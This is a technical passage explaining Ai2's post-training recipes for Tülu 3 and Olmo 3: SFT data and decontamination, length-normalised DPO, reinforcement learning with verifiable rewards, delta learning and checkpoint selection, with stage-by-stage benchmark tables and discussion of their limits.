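The team first collected about 23 million prompts, 22 million of them from a single maths dataset, and selected 939,344 for SFT. According to Ai2's *Tülu 3* announcement, 57% of the selected prompts came from public sources and Ai2 generated the rest. To keep the generated prompts varied, the team asked GPT-4o to write each problem from the viewpoint of one of about 250,000 personas, such as a machine learning researcher. They left out ShareGPT, a popular set of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared the conversations had not agreed to have them used in training.

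Public datasets often contain benchmark questions, so the team searched for runs of eight consecutive tokens that appeared in both a training prompt and a test question. A test question counted as matched if more than half of its tokens lay in runs shared with a single training prompt. This catches a maths problem in which only the numbers differ, but it can miss a paraphrase. A dataset counted as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. Where dropping a contaminated dataset would have hurt the model, the team deleted only the matching prompts, which removed 11.3% of one maths dataset. They also used a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts that Argilla had warned about.

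Ai2 split its benchmarks into a development set, which guided decisions about data and training, and an unseen set, whose scores the team did not look at until the models were finished. The team dropped every dataset contaminated with the unseen benchmarks.

### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, the team built a separate data mixture for each skill to find the best scores it could reach, then combined the mixtures and adjusted them where a skill lagged. They kept existing answers from people and strong models. GPT-4o wrote most of the missing ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the Python problems. In later tests, removing the maths data lowered the 8B model's GSM8K score from 76.2% to 64.1%. Removing the safety data lowered its safety average from 93.1 to 74.7 but hardly changed most other scores.

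The team made two SFT decisions with later stages in mind. Average scores were still rising with more SFT data, but the team stopped adding prompts because it had set aside others for preference training. It also rejected the chat template with the best SFT score, which led by 0.2 points, to avoid inconsistencies in generation later in the pipeline.

### Preference pairs from the SFT checkpoint

The team built its preference pairs much as Argilla had for Notus, by averaging four ratings of each answer, but used newer models to write the answers and GPT-4o to rate them. In some pairs, one answer comes from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. Lambert and colleagues call these pairs on-policy, although the other answer comes from a different model and the pairs stay fixed during training.

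Tülu 3 compared three preference datasets built from the same prompts. One used only answers from other models, another included an answer from an early SFT checkpoint in every pair, and the third mixed the two kinds of pair. Average scores after DPO were higher when the data included the checkpoint's own answers. Even so, only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the final 8B mix, or about 7%, are labelled on-policy.

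A second test compared 100,000 prompts already used in SFT with unused prompts from the same datasets, and the unused prompts did slightly better. But for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, adding only the prompts used in SFT gave a better average than adding both used and unused ones, and the final 8B mix leaves out the unused ones. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by adding more answers to the same prompts left the average about the same.

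### Length-normalised DPO

The team trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \rho_w - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \rho_l\right)\right].$$

As before, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ compare the trained model's probability for each answer with the reference policy's. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, in a preferred answer of 400 tokens and a rejected answer of 100. The totals rise by 8 and 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin in ordinary DPO is $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437 solely because the preferred answer is longer. Dividing each total by the answer's length makes both log-ratios 0.02, so the loss stays at 0.693. Ai2 set $\beta$ to 5, which for a 50-token answer gives the same weight as Zephyr's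 0.1.

In an early comparison on UltraFeedback, the SFT checkpoint averaged 55.7 across the development benchmarks. The best length-normalised DPO run reached 57.3, while ordinary DPO reached 55.2, PPO 55.5 and SimPO 52.9. SimPO had scored highest in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, but they used a chat benchmark and tuned each method separately. This comparison included six configurations of length-normalised DPO, two each of PPO and SimPO, and one of ordinary DPO. The six length-normalised runs ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

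DPO also needed less compute. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team had not tuned PPO's reward model, and they say more tuning might have closed the gap in scores.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

For the last stage, Ai2 used 7,473 problems from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set, and 14,973 prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The objective kept the usual KL penalty, with the DPO checkpoint as the reference policy.

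Ai2 trained with PPO, which needs a value model. The team trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it only to initialise the value model, which worked better than initialising it from the DPO checkpoint. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards made results worse.

### Scores after each stage

The table shows the 8B model's scores on the development benchmarks. For the two coding tests, the score is pass@10, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten samples.

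| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| PopQA, facts about obscure subjects | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| BigBenchHard, reasoning | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| MATH, competition maths | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
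| HumanEval, Python | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| HumanEval+, Python with more tests | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than two-fifths of the rise in the average at that stage. GPT-4 models judge that benchmark and also rated the training pairs. But MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, which have definite right answers, also rose by 8 to 11 points.

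DPO lowered both coding scores. Variety among the ten attempts tends to raise pass@10, so DPO may have lowered the scores by making the samples more alike, rather than by making the model worse at programming.

Safety scores fell the most, mainly on jailbreaks, which are prompts that place a harmful request inside a scenario designed to get past refusals. On the Do-Anything-Now jailbreak test, the 8B model scored 88.3 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. The 70B model's score fell similarly. On XSTest, which also penalises refusing harmless requests, the 8B model improved from 90.4 to 93.3. The four criteria GPT-4o used for its ratings did not include harmlessness, which may explain part of the decline, though Lambert and colleagues do not test this.

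RLVR raised the three scores it targeted by 1.3 to 3.3 points. These gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because training used the same worked examples as the GSM8K evaluation, and the team selected the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores. The average rose by only 0.4 points. Changing only the random seed in SFT moved the average by up to 0.3 points for the 8B model and 2.6 for the 70B model.

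The results on unseen benchmarks are less favourable. DPO raised the 8B model's score on MATH by 10.5 points, but on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen maths test, by only 0.7. Lambert and colleagues suspect formatting is the cause, since their models tended to write in LaTeX (a typesetting language that MATH often requires) even where it interfered with the answer. They also write that the later stages improved unseen coding results, which is true of the 70B model, but the 8B model's score fell from 11.5% to 9.5% and then 7.4%, or from 17 solved problems out of 148 to 11. Tülu 3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the development average, 65.1 to 62.9, but lost on the unseen average, 34.2 to 36.4.

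### Starting RLVR from SFT or from DPO

Since DPO lowers some scores, a developer might want to skip it and go straight from SFT to RLVR. Lambert and colleagues compared RLVR with and without the DPO stage on GSM8K. They started one set of runs from a DPO checkpoint from earlier in development and the other from the weaker SFT checkpoint they had trained it from, using the same four values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.1, for each.

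RLVR reached the same level of reward on the training problems from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints. At the same $\beta$, however, the runs from SFT had a larger KL divergence from their starting checkpoint, because the SFT model was initially further from solving these problems. Ai2 reports bigger gains when starting from SFT, but starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better test scores.

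A rough calculation illustrates the difference in KL. Suppose a model solves every problem with the same probability $p$, and training raises that probability to $q$ while changing nothing else about its answers. The KL divergence is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Going from the SFT model's 76.2% on GSM8K to the final 87.6% gives a distance of 0.041. Starting from the DPO model's 84.3% gives 0.0044, about a ninth as much. The distance matters because, in the GSM8K experiments, models that moved further from their starting point usually had lower averages across all benchmarks. But the comparison leaves out the distance DPO had already covered, so the total distance through DPO may be no shorter than going directly from the SFT model.

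These results suggest that the middle stage improves open-ended answers that no program can check, as the jump on AlpacaEval 2 indicates, and that it can leave RLVR with less to change. The evidence for the second effect comes from one benchmark and checkpoints made during development. The effect did not appear on MATH in the 405B model, where DPO lowered the score from 63.4% to 59.9% and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%.

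Lambert offered another explanation on the Interconnects podcast while discussing Olmo 3, a later Ai2 model. When SFT uses answers from other developers' models, those answers differ greatly from what the base model would write. He thinks SFT on such answers leaves minor flaws in the model's behaviour, which DPO helps to correct.

### What Ai2 released and what others can do with it

| Released item | What another team can do with it |
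|---|---|
| SFT data | Repeat SFT on another base model, or leave out one dataset |
| SFT checkpoints | Test a new preference method without repeating SFT |
| Preference data for each model size | Change some of the pairs, or train a reward model |
| DPO checkpoints | Replace only the reinforcement-learning stage |
| RLVR prompts | Run RLVR from any checkpoint, including the SFT one |
| Reward model | Start PPO's value model as Ai2 did |
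| Final models | Compare complete assistants, or train them further |
| Training and decontamination code | Repeat a stage with the same settings, and check new data for test questions |
| Evaluation suite | Score new models with the same prompts and rules |

The model weights cover all three sizes, which share one 8B reward model. The evaluation suite matters because Lambert and colleagues found that accepting more answer formats on MATH could raise a model's score by up to 10 points. Two teams using different answer-format rules could mistake that difference for an effect of training.

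A team that wants to reduce the loss of safety during DPO could download the 8B SFT checkpoint, add harmlessness to the rating criteria, build new pairs and run DPO with Ai2's code. It could then compare the result with Ai2's DPO checkpoint on the same tests. Starting from the SFT checkpoint saves the 192 GPU-hours of SFT, and Ai2's DPO run took 80 GPU-hours (10 hours on 8 GPUs). Checking whether the improvement survives RLVR would take longer, since Ai2's RLVR run used 520 GPU-hours. The team could use the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B to rate the answers, since it did almost as well as GPT-4o when Ai2 tested both as judges, with an average of 57.2 against 57.3. A team that changed the SFT stage instead would have to regenerate the on-policy pairs, because the released ones contain answers from Ai2's SFT checkpoint.

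Ai2 has since replaced one part of the recipe. *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the guide to its training code, lists a new final model, Tülu 3.1 8B, released in February 2025 and trained with GRPO. Ai2 says this model beats the earlier 8B model on almost every test. Outside researchers have used the Tülu checkpoints to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Ai2's stated reasons for the release concern the whole recipe more than the intermediate weights. Its announcement argues that secrecy about post-training makes results hard to reproduce and obscures how particular fine-tuning strategies affect a model. Lambert and colleagues note that, as of 20 November 2024, no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. They also wanted others to be able to adapt the recipe to new tasks. Outsiders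 can trace what Ai2 added to Llama 3.1 but cannot check what the base model was pretrained on, because Meta has not released that data.

### Three stages for a small team

Tülu 3's recipe was simpler partly because its team was smaller. According to Interconnects, Meta's recipe for Llama 3 ran for six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, used it to pick the best of several sampled answers, and then applied SFT and DPO. Lambert's launch post, *Tülu 3*, puts Meta's post-training team at about 200 people. The Tülu 3 paper has 23 authors, and its contributions list credits nine people with developing the models in the three training stages. Four of those nine worked on all three stages.

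Lambert said on the podcast in 2026 that Ai2 was trying to beat Meta's results but couldn't expand its organisation as far. He called this a big reason for using "three clear stages that are doing slightly different things", each building on the one before. He added that developers never explain very explicitly in their papers how their organisation shapes the recipe. He made these remarks more than a year after the release, but they fit the team's technical choices. The team tried Meta's technique of picking the best sampled answers and dropped it because the gains were small for the computing it required. They also preferred DPO to PPO partly because each experiment needed fewer resources.

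The Tülu 3 recipe carried over with little change to other base models, Ai2's own OLMo 2. When Lambert's podcast guest Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 colleague, asked how the team got from Tülu 3 to OLMo 2, Lambert answered, "We just applied the recipe." Ai2 lists SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, and a shared reward model. Olmo 3 kept the same three stages in 2025 and extended them to models that reason at length before answering.

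## Olmo 3: measuring what each stage adds and loses

Tülu 3 started from a base model whose training data Meta had kept private. In November 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, which it had pretrained itself, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for both sizes after each post-training stage and reports experiments that left out a stage or changed its data. The stages follow the same order as in Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning), but DPO has a different purpose. Ai2 used it mainly to improve the model's reasoning after further imitation had stopped helping.

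### One base model, three branches

Training the base model took three stages of its own. Pretraining the 32B model used 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining used a much smaller selection heavy in maths, code and question answering, and the third stage used long documents. These stages also involved trade-offs. The 32B model's average on maths benchmarks rose from 48.4 after pretraining to 69.7 after midtraining, then fell to 61.4 after the long-document stage.

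Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data, and tested candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. So the Olmo 3 base model had seen a good deal of assistant-like text before SFT began, which blurs the line between base training and post-training.

Three kinds of model branch off from this base. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, which is faster and suits ordinary chat. Olmo 3 RL-Zero goes from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

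| Model | Starting point | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement-learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | Base | 2.27 million | 200,000 | 105,000 |
| Instruct 7B | Think SFT checkpoint | 2.15 million | 260,000 | 172,000 |
| RL-Zero 7B, maths version | Base | None | None | 13,300 |

Ai2 trained Instruct from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. In an earlier test, starting there had raised an intermediate 7B Instruct model's average on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The model's answers stayed short, with no leftover reasoning traces, so the second round of SFT replaced the format of the first while keeping some of the benefit. The source of the benefit is unclear from this comparison, because the better model had gone through two rounds of SFT instead of one, and the extra examples might have helped even without their reasoning traces.

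### The argument for releasing the model flow

Ettinger and colleagues call the whole path from raw data to finished model the "model flow". It includes every stage, checkpoint and item of data, and the software needed to build the model. Ai2's announcement, as InfoQ (2025) quotes it, argues that sharing only the final result "misses the crucial context needed for modifications and improvements". A developer who wants a different kind of assistant can intervene at midtraining or SFT instead of trying to alter a finished one. Ai2's *Olmo 3* also says that users can trace the models back to their training data. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post on the release, says that fully open models also need to compete on performance, and can't just replicate what others had 6 to 12 months earlier.

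Ai2 had already published stage checkpoints for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 before it released Olmo 3, although InfoQ contrasts Olmo 3 with earlier releases that offered only final weights. Compared with Tülu 3, the important addition in Olmo 3 is the base model's data.

RL-Zero shows why that data matters. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning with random rewards could improve some open-weight models about as much as rewards for correct answers. One explanation is that these models had seen the test questions during base training, and that almost any further training brought out the memorised answers. Outside researchers can't check this while the base data is private. Ai2 removed overlaps between RL-Zero's training problems and its own pretraining and midtraining data, then ran a control with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the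 gains from genuine rewards.

A second RL-Zero experiment compared two early midtrained models. The one that had seen too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer solutions during reinforcement learning. Someone with only the finished models might have blamed the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Olmo 3's openness is limited because much of its post-training data consists of answers from other developers' models, including DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and models from Alibaba's Qwen family. An outsider can trace an Olmo 3 behaviour to an example that a Qwen model wrote, but can't find out where the Qwen model learned it.

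### Time and cost

Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

The nine days included a lot of repeated training. For SFT, Ai2 trained with four learning rates in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours, then spent another 12 hours evaluating and combining the results. A full set of DPO runs took about 18 hours, though an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days. The final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, with 20 of the 28 machines generating answers and the other eight updating the weights.

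After the release, Ai2 continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price. These figures exclude the research that produced the recipe, which Ai2 had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of the computing budget during that work.

### Delta learning

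After SFT, Ai2 wanted to improve the Think model further with answers from Qwen3 32B, one of the few strong reasoning models that show their full traces, but more SFT on those answers made the model worse. Ai2 took its solution from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a study that shares several researchers with Olmo 3.

Delta learning pairs an answer from one model with an answer from a weaker model, and uses DPO to train a model to prefer the first. The delta learning hypothesis is that this can improve the trained model even when the preferred answer is no better than what it already writes. SFT on that answer would be useless or harmful, but the difference between the two answers can still provide a useful training signal.

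Geng and colleagues first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model, averaged 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
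| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model's heading count towards the number in its training examples. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised the count far above three. The last two rows are controls. DPO changed the count little when both responses had the same number of headings and lowered it when the preference was reversed, which suggests that the direction of the difference produced the effect.

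This is because SFT trains the model to reproduce a target, while the DPO loss depends only on how the two answers differ. Suppose we score a model's answers on sound reasoning and on some unwanted habit, such as restating the question. The model being trained is at (8, 0), the stronger source of answers is at (6, 5), and the weaker one is at (2, 5). SFT on the stronger source moves the model towards (6, 5), so it reasons worse and picks up the habit. DPO uses the difference between the sources, which is (4, 0). Their shared habit cancels, so DPO pushes the model only towards better reasoning.

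The same cancellation may have kept DPO from teaching Zephyr when to stop writing, but here it helps because it removes something the model should avoid.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Two weak teachers can each give misleading labels, but if one performs better than the other, the difference between their labels is still a useful training signal. Learning from that difference improves an already strong student with high probability.

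The simplified picture also points to two risks. If the weaker model's answers are shorter as well as worse, DPO will also teach the model to write more. Training can also go too far, because a direction has no natural end point. The model with 81 headings had turned nearly every word into a heading, which counts as a success on the chosen measure but would be useless to a reader.

The effects were smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight of them. Training it with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B Llama model raised the average to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2.

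Geng and colleagues ran a more practical test with the 8B SFT checkpoint that Ai2 had published with Tülu 3. They kept Tülu 3's preference prompts but replaced the answers, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the preferred ones and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the rejected ones. Their model matched Tülu 3's average across 11 benchmarks without GPT-4o's ratings, which had cost about $10,000. Because the published checkpoint gave them the same starting weights and they kept the same prompts, they could test the preference data almost in isolation.

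### Contrast against imitation in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3 Think's preference data, Qwen3 32B generated the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues compared two uses of this data, starting from a development version of the 7B SFT checkpoint. The average below covers ten benchmarks, including AIME (competition maths) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
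|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of preferred answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered every one of the ten scores. DPO used the same preferred answers, and the average rose by 2.6 points.

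This is good evidence that the Olmo team was right to switch methods, but it is a weaker test of the delta learning hypothesis than it may seem. In the strict form of the hypothesis, the preferred answers are no better than the trained model's own, but here they came from a model that scored 13 points higher. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that these answers were still weaker than the ones the model had already learned from in SFT. Ai2's data preparation gives this some support. Ai2 had checked many of the SFT answers for correctness, for instance by running code against tests, but it filtered the preferred answers in the DPO data only for topic and for mentions of other models.

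Other explanations are possible. Qwen3 32B may reason in a different style from the models that wrote the SFT data, and a 7B model could lose ability while it adjusts. DPO also has a reference policy that discourages large changes, which continued SFT lacks. The comparison doesn't include the reversed and equal pairs that Geng and colleagues used as controls, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

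The experiments for the Instruct model give more direct evidence that contrast matters. Ai2 tried to modernise the preference data from OLMo 2 by using better models to write the answers and a better GPT model to judge them. This did not help. Ettinger and colleagues suspect the answers had all become too good to differ much, so they deliberately made the rejected ones worse.

| Preference data for a 7B Instruct development checkpoint | Average on nine benchmarks |
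|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer answers and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Tunstall and colleagues had done the opposite for Zephyr, picking the rejected answer at random because they wanted harder pairs. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Zephyr's answers came from 2023 models that varied widely in quality, so a randomly picked answer was probably still clearly worse than the preferred one.

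Combining the two kinds of pair raised the average score above that of delta learning alone, but about 70% of the improvement came from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The topic of the prompts was a poor guide to what the model would learn. Adding more code prompts to the preference data lowered scores on code benchmarks, perhaps because the paired answers differed mainly in ways unrelated to coding.

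### DPO before reinforcement learning

Few open reasoning models had gone through all three stages when Ai2 built Olmo 3, and some frontier recipes leave out DPO. Ai2 therefore tested whether DPO was worth keeping.

Its reinforcement learning differs from Tülu 3's in ways that affect the role of the earlier checkpoints. Ai2 replaced PPO with a version of GRPO and removed the KL penalty, so the DPO checkpoint supplies the starting weights but no longer acts as a reference policy. It also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards:

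$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

If one of eight answers is correct, that answer now gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 2.65 under standard GRPO. If four are correct, each gets 0.5 instead of 1. Standard GRPO gives extra weight to problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves, and the new formula reduces that extra weight. For maths, code and checkable instructions, a program still provides the reward. For general chat, Qwen3 32B scores the answer between 0 and 1, so this stage is broader than RLVR in the strict sense.

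The table shows the main comparison for the 7B Think model. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and the average again covers ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

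DPO added 2.6 points when no reinforcement learning followed and 2.2 points when it did. If the two stages had taught the same things, the second figure would be much smaller. The comparison seems reasonably fair to the model without DPO, because Ai2 had tested the individual reinforcement-learning datasets on an SFT checkpoint and each model trained on problems filtered to suit its starting point.

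These are single runs, however. Ettinger and colleagues measured elsewhere how much each benchmark score varies when they evaluate the same model again. If those variations are independent, the standard deviation is roughly 0.2 points for the average and 0.3 for a difference between two averages, so evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 2.2. But that estimate doesn't measure how much the result would vary if Ai2 repeated the training. In Tülu 3, changing only the SFT seed moved the 70B model's average by more than 2.2 points.

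The GPQA result may also be unreliable. GPQA has the highest variance of the benchmarks that Ai2 measured, and the released 7B Think model, which Ai2 evaluated three times, scored 46.2 on it, well below the 50.2 in this comparison. GPQA accounts for a third of the gap between the two models with reinforcement learning, and without it the gap shrinks to about 1.6 points.

The benefit of DPO depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did little to improve, the DPO model kept its lead throughout. On Omega, a maths benchmark that the training targeted directly, both models ended with similar scores. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtakes the DPO model after reinforcement learning, but their table shows it ahead by at most half a point on IFEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

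A longer run might have narrowed the gap further. Each model in the comparison had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but the 32B Think model was still improving after 2,300, when Ai2 stopped for lack of computing power. By then its AIME 2025 score had risen to 78.1, from 72.5 at the first release. So the experiment supports DPO as an efficient step when the amount of reinforcement learning is fixed, but it doesn't establish that a model trained without DPO would still end up worse after a longer run.

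#### What the pass@k scores add

A preference stage could raise ordinary scores by making a model reliably give correct answers it previously gave only sometimes. That would leave less room for reinforcement learning, which does much the same. Pass@k helps test this because it gives credit if any of k attempts is correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the DPO model beat the SFT model at every k up to 32, even though its outputs were less varied. By contrast, pass@10 on coding had fallen after DPO for Tülu 3's 8B model.

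Ettinger and colleagues conclude that DPO expanded what the model can solve, but the data also fit a more cautious reading, in which DPO made rare solutions slightly more common without adding any that the model could not already reach. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32. At 5% per attempt the chance is 81%, so a small increase in the success rate could raise pass@32 a lot. Larger values of k would help to distinguish the two readings. The distinction matters less for the next stage, because both readings imply that more problems will produce the occasional success that GRPO requires.

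### Gains and losses in the released models

The next table gives selected scores for the released models. Like IFEval, IFBench tests whether models follow checkable instructions, but Ai2 did not use it to make development decisions.

| Model and benchmark | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| 32B Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| 32B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
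| 32B Instruct, PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| 32B Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 7B Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| 7B Think, IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| 7B Think, safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 32B Think (3.0), AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

The 32B Instruct model became far better at competition maths, and reinforcement learning contributed more of the gain than DPO did. Some of that gain may come from longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME and MATH scores rise with response length, and the 32B model could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning.

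By contrast, chat quality as measured by AlpacaEval rose 27.5 points with DPO and then fell 9.9 in the final stage. In an experiment on the 7B Think model, training only on checkable instructions lowered AlpacaEval scores, and mixing in chat tasks graded by a model prevented this. The 32B models' scores fell despite that mix. With the extended training for Olmo 3.1, the Think model's AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1, the same as after SFT, while its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

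DPO slightly weakened the Think models' instruction-following, and reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. The loss is a little surprising because Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B by 25 points on IFEval. Evidently, a large difference in ability between two models does not ensure that DPO will transfer every part of it. Improving IFEval scores was easier with reinforcement learning because its training prompts used the same kinds of constraint as the benchmark. But scores also rose on IFBench, which makes it more likely that the model learned something general.

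Safety scores show no consistent pattern. DPO lowered the 32B Instruct model's score by 3.2 points but slightly raised the scores of the 7B Instruct model and both Think models. Like Tülu 3's ratings, Olmo 3's delta pairs may not reward harmlessness, because a 32B model reasons better than a 0.6B model but is not necessarily better at recognising a harmful request. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think raised its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, although safety was not one of the four domains in that stage's training data. Outside researchers have also examined how Olmo 3's DPO data affects sycophancy.

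### How Ai2 chose the checkpoints

Each column of such a table shows one checkpoint that Ai2 picked from several. For the SFT stage of Think, Ai2 trained candidates for two epochs at different learning rates and compared them on its benchmarks. It then ran what it calls "vibe tests", reading the best candidates' answers to a set of questions.

The final SFT checkpoint did not come from any single run. Ai2 merged two checkpoints that had trained at different learning rates by taking a weighted average of their weights:

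$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

Models that share a starting point often work well when combined like this, and the merged model sometimes outperforms both originals. The clearest example in Olmo 3 is from midtraining, where two runs of the 32B base model with differently ordered data scored 66.8 and 65.4 on maths, and their merged model scored 69.7.

For DPO, Ai2 varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving after the other two had begun to decline. Any choice of how many pairs to use therefore favours some abilities over others, and a different choice would have changed the scores in the DPO column.

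In most of the preference pairs, the better answer was also longer, which is the first of the two risks in the simplified picture of delta learning. Without a length filter, DPO made the Instruct model wordy, so Ai2 removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered maths scores after DPO, but the team almost always preferred the model with shorter answers in its vibe tests.

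The model with shorter answers was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. After that stage, it outperformed the version that had scored higher after DPO, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that at 7B, with answers limited to 8,000 tokens, a concise model uses the available tokens better. For Instruct, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that did better in the vibe tests. It then chose between the results by average score, length and another round of vibe tests.

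Each change from one column of the stage tables to the next combines the effects of a training method, a new dataset and a choice among candidate checkpoints, which can't be separated using the tables alone. The choice also tends to inflate the scores, because Ai2 selected checkpoints using many of the same benchmarks that it reports. If four learning rates produced equally good models and the average score varied by 0.2 points between evaluations, the highest-scoring of the four would look about 0.2 points better than it is. That is negligible compared with the rise on AIME, but not compared with some of the smaller differences. When the DPO checkpoint is chosen because it best prepares the model for reinforcement learning, its scores understate what DPO could have achieved as the last stage.

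The SFT labels are also easy to misread. The 32B Instruct model scored 8.2 on AIME "after SFT", but its training started from the Think SFT model, which scored 66.2 and had already learned to write long reasoning traces. The Instruct model then learned to leave them out.

Experiments that leave out a stage, such as the comparison of DPO and RLVR, are better evidence of what each stage adds or loses than the stage tables. The released SFT and DPO checkpoints would let another team repeat that comparison with several random seeds and longer training. According to Ettinger and colleagues, their improved code completes one pass through the 7B reinforcement-learning data in seven days on five machines. With eight GPUs per machine, that is about 6,700 GPU-hours, or $13,000 per run at the price they use.

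## ORPO: combining the supervised and preference stages

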